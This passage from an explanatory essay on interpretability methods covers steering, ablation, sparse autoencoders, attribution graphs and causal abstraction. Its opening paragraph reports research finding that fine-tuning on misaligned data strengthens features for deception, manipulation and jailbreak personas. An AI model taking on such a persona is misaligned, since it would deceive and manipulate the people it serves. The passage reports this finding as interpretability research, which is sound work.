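Vetter and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that one feature is the only cause. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. If steering any of several features can control the same behaviour, successfully steering one does not show that it acts alone. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the causal features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source for such a persona, but the matching documents are evidence only of an association.

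### Strengths that never occur naturally

Suppose that a later part of the network computes ReLU(f − 3), where f is the strength of some feature, and that f never exceeds 2 in ordinary text. Steering the feature to f = 10 gives an output of 7. Ablating it in ordinary text, by setting f to 0, changes nothing because the output is already zero. Steering has therefore revealed a real connection in the network, but one that is never active in ordinary text.

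Labelling a feature by its strongest activations adds to this problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Steering at a very high strength therefore tests a feature where its label fits best, at activation levels that ordinary text produces least often.

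Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering can vary oddly with its strength. Their version of Llama 3.1 normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering with a tennis feature produced "soccer" at a coefficient of 1 and "tennis" only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5, but hot tea at 6. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength they tried.

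These cases are a warning to anyone who hopes to control a model precisely, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Each is a single continuation. The tennis feature may have raised the probability of "tennis" steadily while "soccer" remained slightly more likely at the lower setting. Measuring that probability at a range of strengths would show whether the effect really changes direction. (Whether steering controls a model better than a well-written prompt is a separate, practical question.)

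To avoid extreme values, researchers usually ablate a feature where it is normally active, or give it a value from another real input, as Marks and colleagues did with "The teachers". The combination of features may still be unnatural. If researchers paste a plural feature into a sentence about one teacher, the other features keep their values from the singular sentence, and perhaps no real sentence would produce that activation. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful control because it shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

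### When either of two features is enough

Ablation at natural strength can miss a cause altogether. Let a and b be the strengths of two features, both equal to 1, and let the output be the larger of the two:

- With both features present, the output is max(1, 1) = 1.
- With only a removed, it is max(0, 1) = 1.
- With only b removed, it is max(1, 0) = 1.
- With both removed, it is max(0, 0) = 0.

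Removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but removing both changes it completely. Philosophers call such an output overdetermined. A researcher who ablated the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters. One who raised feature a to 3 would see the output rise to 3 and conclude that this feature matters a great deal. Each would have correctly measured a different quantity.

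A user's insults and capital letters could easily activate different features, either of which is enough to make the model apologise. Ablating the "insult" feature then wouldn't prevent an apology, but that wouldn't show that the insults played no part in it.

Ablating one feature at a time is also misleading in the opposite case, where the output requires both features. If the output is min(a, b) and both features are 1, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature then seems to account for all of the output. The two effects add up to twice the output, so the effects of single ablations can't be treated as shares of it.

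To detect overdetermination, researchers can ablate features in groups, or ablate one after removing another. They can't try every group, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs alone. They need a hypothesis about which features might have the same effect, and features with similar directions or labels are an obvious place to start. Marks and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing a whole group of gender-related features.

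Running a separate experiment for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate a feature's effect by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the metric at the starting point. This estimate can also be wrong. If the output is max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9, then at first the output falls by as much as a does, so the estimate predicts that removing a will lower the output by 1. It actually falls by only 0.1, because the output equals b once a drops below 0.9. Averaging the slope along the path from a = 1 to a = 0 gives the right answer, since the slope is 1 for the first tenth of the path and zero afterwards. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope at ten points. They found the simpler estimate accurate for most features, but not for those in the earliest parts of the network.

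### Compensation by later layers

In the example with max(a, b), both features were active from the start. A network may also have a backup that becomes active only after the ablation. Suppose a later layer computes b = 1 − a and the output is a + b. In the original run, a = 1 and b = 0, so the entire output of 1 comes from a. If a researcher sets a to zero, b rises to 1 and the output stays at 1.

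To correct for this, we can ablate a while holding b at its original value of 0, which makes the output fall to 0. This measures the direct effect of a, whereas the first experiment measured the total effect, which includes the network's adjustment. The total effect is the relevant one for someone who wants to stop a behaviour, because a backup could restore it. If the aim is to find out what produced the original output, the direct effect is more informative, because b originally contributed nothing. Sun and colleagues similarly held a model's rescaling factor fixed to find out how a pair of dense features affected the model's certainty.

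Joshi and colleagues note that inserting a state may show that it is sufficient to change a behaviour, but other pathways may be sufficient too. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test in both directions, by restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is missing and removing it from a run where the behaviour occurs. If both tests succeed, the causal claim is much stronger. If only the removal test fails, we still can't dismiss the component, because a backup or a second cause would preserve the behaviour.

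### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's error is the part of an activation that its reconstruction misses. No feature describes the error, but the network can still use it. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, the error was between 1% and 15% of the variance. But when they studied how the model chooses singular or plural verbs, removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP blocks did less harm.

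They solve this by leaving the error in place and treating it as one more component with its own effect. A study can then report how much of a behaviour passes through named features and how much through the unexplained remainder. They also found that ablating only a few features destroyed the model's performance on the verb task, even with all the errors left in place. So the errors alone could not produce the behaviour, although the model did badly without them.

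Leaving the error in place has a cost, because part of a feature may be hiding in it. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, the encoder gave the activation d₁ + d₂ strengths of only ½ and ½. The error was therefore the other half, ½·d₁ + ½·d₂. Ablating the first feature and keeping the error gives

(d₁ + d₂) − ½·d₁ = ½·d₁ + d₂

If the network added a full d₁ to the activation, the experimenter has removed only half of it. A weak effect may then mean the ablation was incomplete rather than that the feature is unimportant.

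### Features that hardly affect the output

Some features may help an SAE reconstruct activations but have almost no effect on the network's behaviour. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that an SAE may learn more about the structure of the data set than about the network's computation, so there is only indirect reason to think that the directions it finds matter to that computation.

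Braun and colleagues propose training SAEs to preserve the network's output instead. To train these end-to-end SAEs, they replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and adjust the dictionary to reduce the difference between the new output probabilities and the original ones. In the earlier example, an ordinary SAE could drop the small component that decided between "yes" and "no" with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but an end-to-end SAE would be penalised for every wrong answer that resulted. They found that end-to-end SAEs preserved more of the network's performance with fewer features, which were just as interpretable.

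End-to-end training has two drawbacks as a source of explanations. An SAE trained this way might preserve the network's output while changing how the later layers compute it. The method also weakens one argument for features, which is that they affect the output even though their training never used it. End-to-end training does use the output, so it selects for features that affect it. Checking whether a feature's effect matches its label is still a fair test, because the training doesn't use labels.

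Researchers can also use ordinary SAEs and measure their features' effects afterwards, with suitable controls. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using tasks that require the model to use information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, such as the label "find" to the words "produce" and "smell", and the model has to give the right label when the words appear again among distractors. They selected features active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, which gave nine features for a TopK SAE.

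Ablating these nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, the researchers ablated 20 different sets of nine other features with similar frequencies and average strengths, which left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across four tasks and three types of SAE, ablating the selected features always reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls, though sometimes only slightly. For copying a word with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% with the selected features ablated and 98.3% with the controls ablated. The researchers added the SAE's error back each time, so the loss of accuracy does not come from poor reconstruction.

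### What a feature responds to and what it does

How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the network's prediction. Templeton and colleagues ablated features one by one and reported, in a footnote cited by Ronge and colleagues, that the effects correlated much better with an estimate of each feature's influence on the prediction than with its activation strength. Attribution graphs, which join features into circuits, rely on similar estimates of influence.

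Hoang and colleagues then tested whether a feature has the same effect each time it is active. They ablated one active feature at a time in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. To exclude reconstruction error, they compared the reconstruction with the feature to the one without it. Each context gives one vector of logit changes. If the feature has a single consistent effect, these vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

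The researchers compared two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features are tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features take part in an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. Hardly any features of either kind had one consistent direction of effect. Among the value-like features with enough data, 25 out of 10,632 did, or about 0.2%. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied mostly within a few dimensions. Of 239 pointer-like selections, only three had a single direction, and the method could not assign any pattern to 159.

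The result comes from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature. But there is good reason to expect it. Ablating a feature always removes the same direction from the activation, but the effect on the output also depends on how later layers process the rest of the prompt. A feature labelled "France" might raise the score of "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another.

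A pointer-like feature can play a very consistent role even if its effects on the logits are inconsistent. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word. Ablating it lowers the logit of "apple" by 1 when the word is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 1 when the word is "car". Written as changes to these two logits, the effects are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are perpendicular, so by this measure they have nothing in common. If we instead measured the change in the logit of *whichever word the prompt calls for*, the effect would be −1 both times. Hoang and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy when they removed such features together, which fits this reading. A fixed steering vector could not reproduce the effect, because it would push towards the same words in every prompt, but an explanation could still state what the feature does.

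## Whether features joined into circuits amount to a mechanism

A list of features that cause an output is not yet a mechanism, because a mechanism includes the organisation of its parts. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and ablating any one of its "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" features makes this answer less likely. All three features are causes of the answer, but they could be arranged in at least two ways. The Dallas feature might activate the Texas feature, which then combines with the capital feature to promote "Austin". Or the Dallas feature might promote "Austin" directly, because the two names often occur together, while the Texas feature promotes it independently. To find out, we would have to ablate the Dallas feature and see whether the Texas feature weakens.

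### From causes to roles to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for inferring mechanisms, drawn largely from problems neuroscientists have faced. They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, neuroscientists could still read the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective for these details. Researchers should also separate the information a system contains from the information it uses. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how the person will categorise it. Hu and colleagues also place a condition on all five principles, which is that every such inference depends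 on how researchers take the measurement.

Their next principle distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers briefly silence a certain song region in its brain, but eventually recovers if they destroy the region permanently. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate breakdown does not reveal what the region itself contributes. Compensation by later layers causes a similar difficulty in language models. To establish a role, researchers should state which operation they think the component performs, then predict where the effect of an intervention will appear and which later quantities will change or stay the same.

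Knowing each component's role is not enough to know how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity by itself, both might have maintained it redundantly, or each might have needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either half can maintain the activity, and a connection between them lets the intact half restore the other. Silencing only one half could not have shown this, because that half might have recovered without help.

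The remaining principle is to check which parts of an account still hold when the network or the conditions change, and to reconsider the unit of explanation if some don't. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components carrying it out changed. In such a case, the algorithm may be a better unit of explanation than any particular feature.

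### Transcoders and replacement models

Training an SAE on every layer would supply candidate parts of a mechanism but not the connections between them. An MLP lies between the features of one layer and those of the next, and its neurons respond nonlinearly, so one feature's effect on another can depend on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It works like an SAE, except that it takes the MLP's input and uses its active features to predict the MLP's output.

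Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the third MLP, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃·a₁ + D₂₃·a₂ + D₃₃·a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths at the first three layers, and each matrix D holds the directions that one layer's features write into the third MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features,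 with 235 active per token and an average error of about 21.7%.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder and keeping the original's attention layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But errors at one layer also feed into the next, so the replacement diverges from the original as it runs.

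To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the network rescales its activations, using the values recorded on that prompt. They also add the transcoder's error back at each layer and token, so the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence for the features, because even an untrained transcoder would match if its error were added back.

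### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the parts of a local replacement model contribute to one output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the errors, and the possible output tokens. Each edge is the source's strength multiplied by the weight of its direct connection to the target. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

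Suppose a Texas feature has three inputs. A Dallas feature with strength 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2, a "state" feature with strength 1 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.2, and an error node contributes 0.1. The total is 1.5, of which the Dallas feature supplies 80%. If the total exceeds the Texas feature's threshold, the feature fires and contributes to later nodes in the same way. These shares hold only for this prompt, since another prompt would produce different attention patterns.

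Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles in that prompt. For instance, they can group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

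### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use both arrangements described at the start of this section together.

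Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and their labels before testing them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened but the group for naming capitals hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" group, the group for naming capitals weakened while the Texas group stayed largely the same. Suppressing the group for naming capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. These results provide evidence about how the features are organised, because they include effects on other features as well as on the answer.

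To test the role of the Texas features more directly, the researchers ran the same question about Oakland and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had only made the model more confident in whatever answer it was forming, swapping them for California features would not have produced the capital of California. The swap also worked for other places, though some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

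The results are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate state for Texas, but they don't show how much that state contributed to the original answer. The direct path from Dallas also contributed, and the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, which no text can produce.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku used more clearly distinct paths to add 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit, using a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95.

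There is a mathematical reason for having a separate feature for 6 and 9. The input to a feature before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so for any such feature

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

where f is the input minus the threshold. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature then also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot be computed from the two numbers in one step. The features for particular pairs of digits provide the missing step.

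When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly shows that separate paths handle the last digit and the size of the sum, but it can't be used to predict exactly what happens when one of them is suppressed.

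### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are selected successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs' biggest gap is in explaining attention. They show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, that the model attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified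 1945 as correct.

Errors can also hide the origin of a behaviour. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Because the graphs show only active features, they also miss cases where it matters that a feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku confidently answers a question about a famous person requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

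Grouping features by hand brings back the problem of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A group labelled "say 'during'" may therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism each time.

### The surrogate objection

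An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it explains the original only if the two work the same way. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to a model organism, such as a mouse that researchers study to learn about people. They argue that researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, but that two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps, as with the two ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 4.

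The criterion is somewhat stricter than this comparison suggests, because a cross-layer transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, not only the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope this helps, but acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism. They describe a possible mismatch on a prompt about Copenhagen. Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer transcoder replaced the repeated Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

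The best reply to Šekrst and Geld's objection, which they give themselves, is that Lindsey and colleagues checked their predictions on the original model. Haiku, not the replacement, gave the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement badly misrepresented Haiku's computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the manipulated features still come from the transcoder.

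How much a check supports the graph depends on what the researchers measure. They hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph and do not support it. Effects on later features and on the model's answer can disagree with the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on the answers. Even these tests are coarse, because researchers usually change a whole group of features and often choose the layer where the change has the largest effect. They also keep the original attention patterns fixed, so the tests exclude any effect the change would have had on attention.

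Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best possible scaling, this leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the squared size of an effect unpredicted. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers. Long chains, which are often what makes a graph interesting, are therefore less trustworthy than short connections.

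Other methods provide a further check. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are often active before the second line begins. In 2026, the developers of natural language autoencoders tested this without a transcoder. According to Šekrst and Geld, the autoencoders' descriptions of the activation at the line break mentioned an intention to end with "rabbit". When the developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activation, the line ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case that year, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions attributed this to a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed it.

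This agreement is valuable because a method that doesn't use transcoders would be unlikely to reproduce their artefacts. It supports the claim that the planned word is present and influences the line, but it doesn't confirm every connection in the graph. Outsiders can also make and test such graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library for finding feature circuits, and Anthropic has released graphs that it had not yet analysed.

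### Causal abstraction

The Dallas experiment tested a simple algorithm that finds the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Causal abstraction defines, in general, what it means for a network to implement such an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

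Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that represent a variable with those from another input, and let the network continue. They make the same swap in the algorithm. For the capitals algorithm, replacing the value of "state" in the Dallas run with its value from the Oakland run should produce "Sacramento". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

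The variable need not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers can transform the activation with an invertible function, called an alignment map, swap part of the result, and then transform it back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

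Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly, although these models could not do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet with an eight-layer map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of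 training.

These maps worked on new sentences but failed on names not seen in training, so testing on new names can expose a map that has memorised its training data. Some algorithms were also still hard to fit in practice. In a separate task with a small network, even the complicated map performed at about chance for an algorithm that copies its first input, probably because the map was too small.

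SAE and transcoder features are straight directions, so an attribution graph cannot use the complicated maps that the proof relies on. But the restriction to directions needs justification, and features such as the circle of weekdays suggest that it may not suit every variable. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely than complicated ones did, which is some evidence for linear maps, though they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

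### Many circuits for one behaviour

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer either. A small network can show why. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1, and it has four internal neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is ½·(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½·(h₃ + h₄), and anything above ¼ counts as 1.

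| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete h₃ and h₄, the output is 0, ½, ½ and 0, which still counts as XOR. The surviving circuit computes "a or b, but not both". If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, the output is the same, but the circuit computes "a without b, or b without a". Each circuit is enough to produce XOR by itself, and they use different intermediate steps. Someone who found only one of them would have a correct but incomplete account, because the full explanation includes both.

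Interpreting a single neuron is harder. Since h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, we can read it as "a or b" by counting 1 and 2 as true, or as "a and b" by counting only 2. Both readings are consistent with everything the complete network does on its four inputs. An interchange intervention distinguishes them. If we run the network on inputs 0, 0 but give h₁ the value it has on inputs 0, 1, the output rises to ½, which counts as 1. If h₁ represented "a and b", the swap should have changed nothing, because "a and b" is false for both pairs of inputs.

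Targeted interventions don't always single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

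As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to one, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

These figures partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit counts as perfect if it produces the right outputs when everything else is removed, even if the complete network gets its answer mainly by another route. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all the network's states, or to give a causal reason for leaving some out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit. If the method allows too many kinds of explanation, researchers should restrict the kinds they accept. If the network really has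 several sufficient pathways, researchers need more targeted interventions.

It is unclear how serious the problem is in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so size by itself does not seem to remove the ambiguity. But small networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model uses the same layers for a vast number of tasks, but it is far too large for anyone to count its circuits.

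## Simplicity, reach and practical use as grounds for accepting an explanation

Experiments sometimes fail to decide between two explanations of a network. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) described contradictory mechanisms for how the same model solves an algorithmic task, and both explanations appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case, then look for explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true and so give people a reason to prefer it to a rival. They use these virtues to rank explanations that already meet the four conditions for validity (model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable).

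### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their explanatory virtues from four traditions. Bayesians value accuracy, the probability P(x | E) that an explanation E gives to the existing data x. Thomas Kuhn's list also includes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success with data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed. A fruitful explanation has reach, because it works outside the problem that prompted it. The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are hard to vary, and Hempel and Oppenheim required explanations to contain general laws.

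An explanation also gains if it connects facts with one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this co-explanation and define it as

log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …) ]

Suppose a model translates the word "bridge" correctly into French and into German, and an explanation gives each success a probability of ½. If the explanation treats the two successes as unrelated, their joint probability is ¼. The ratio of this to the product of their separate probabilities is 1, and its logarithm is zero. If the explanation derives both from one shared variable, so that the translations succeed or fail together, the joint probability is ½, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is one bit. Unification is the average of this logarithm over the data that the explanation predicts.

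One proposal makes "hard to vary" precise by giving each explanation E a score of log P(x | E) − k(E), where the first term measures how well E fits the data x and k measures complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Take the label "mentions of coffee" for a feature that fires on "espresso" but not on "ristretto". Adding "except ristretto" might add 12 bits of complexity. If ristretto is so rare that the exception improves the fit by only 3 bits, the edit lowers the score by 9 bits, so the simple label is better. An account of a model's answer is easy to vary if it lists a feature with no effect on that answer, because deleting the feature gives a shorter account that fits just as well.

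### Features and beetles

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate SAEs well on falsifiability. A dictionary learned from one set of texts yields predictions about others that can fail. They rate SAEs as only moderately hard to vary. One reason is that, as Braun and colleagues found, some features help to reconstruct activations but hardly affect the output, so the strengths of those features are free parameters in any account of behaviour. Another is that researchers tend to enlarge the dictionary, or allow more active features, without an independent reason.

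The poor ratings are for unification and general laws. An SAE uses one dictionary for all of a layer's activations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as some co-explanation. But they wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They borrow the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband's distinction between sciences that look for general laws and those that describe particular cases in ever more detail.

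Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned these ratings by judgement, using a rubric, and did not calculate them from their formulas. The ratings apply to the method as a whole, and a particular explanation can do better. For instance, the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features covers both the model's confident answers about famous people and its refusals to answer questions about invented ones.

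The beetle comparison fits most feature catalogues, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a catalogue can be the start of a theory. A theory would need general statements about which variables a network learns from its data, or how it combines them. Many of the regularities in SAE research are about SAEs rather than networks, such as the finding that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Elhage and colleagues came closer to a law about networks. They found that a network can store more variables in the same space when each is rarer, but their evidence comes from toy models.

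### Simplicity as description length

Simplicity can mean having few parts or having a short description. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours descriptions with few parts. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue that researchers should instead choose the SAE that gives the shortest description. They call this an MDL-SAE, after "minimum description length".

Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. As in the bit count for Dennett's test, each active feature costs the bits for its number in the dictionary and for its strength. With L₀ active features, D features in the dictionary and B bits per strength, the message takes at most about

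L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct activations equally well, and recording the strength of each active feature takes 8 bits. One SAE has 2¹⁴ features (about 16,000), with 50 active at a time. The other has 2²⁰ (about a million), with 45 active at a time.

- The smaller dictionary needs 50 × (8 + 14) = 1,100 bits.
- The larger dictionary needs 45 × (8 + 20) = 1,260 bits.

The larger dictionary's description uses fewer active features but is longer, because each feature takes more bits to identify. It would be shorter than the smaller dictionary's description only if it used 39 or fewer active features.

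Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token. At 7 bits per strength, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly. A dictionary at the other extreme has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The formula adds 7 bits for the strength to 1,999 bits for the entry's number, which gives 2,006. The paper reports 13,993 because it multiplies the two numbers instead. The SAE still has the shortest message, though it recovers only 93% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

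A short description is not always a good explanation. Someone with a copy of GPT-2 could recompute every activation exactly from the text, which takes about 16 bits per token to send. The copy is large, but it has to be sent only once. If length were all that mattered, the best explanation of the activations would be an instruction to run the network on the text.

Ayonrinde and colleagues can exclude this answer because they also require independent additivity. This means that people can understand each part of an explanation separately and then add up what they have understood, as with "big", "blue" and "ball". An SAE's decoder meets this requirement for reconstruction because each feature adds its own vector, but a whole network doesn't meet it. The requirement therefore favours features, and description length then helps to choose among dictionaries. It is less certain that people can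 also understand the features' *effects* separately, because Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect on the output usually varies with the context.

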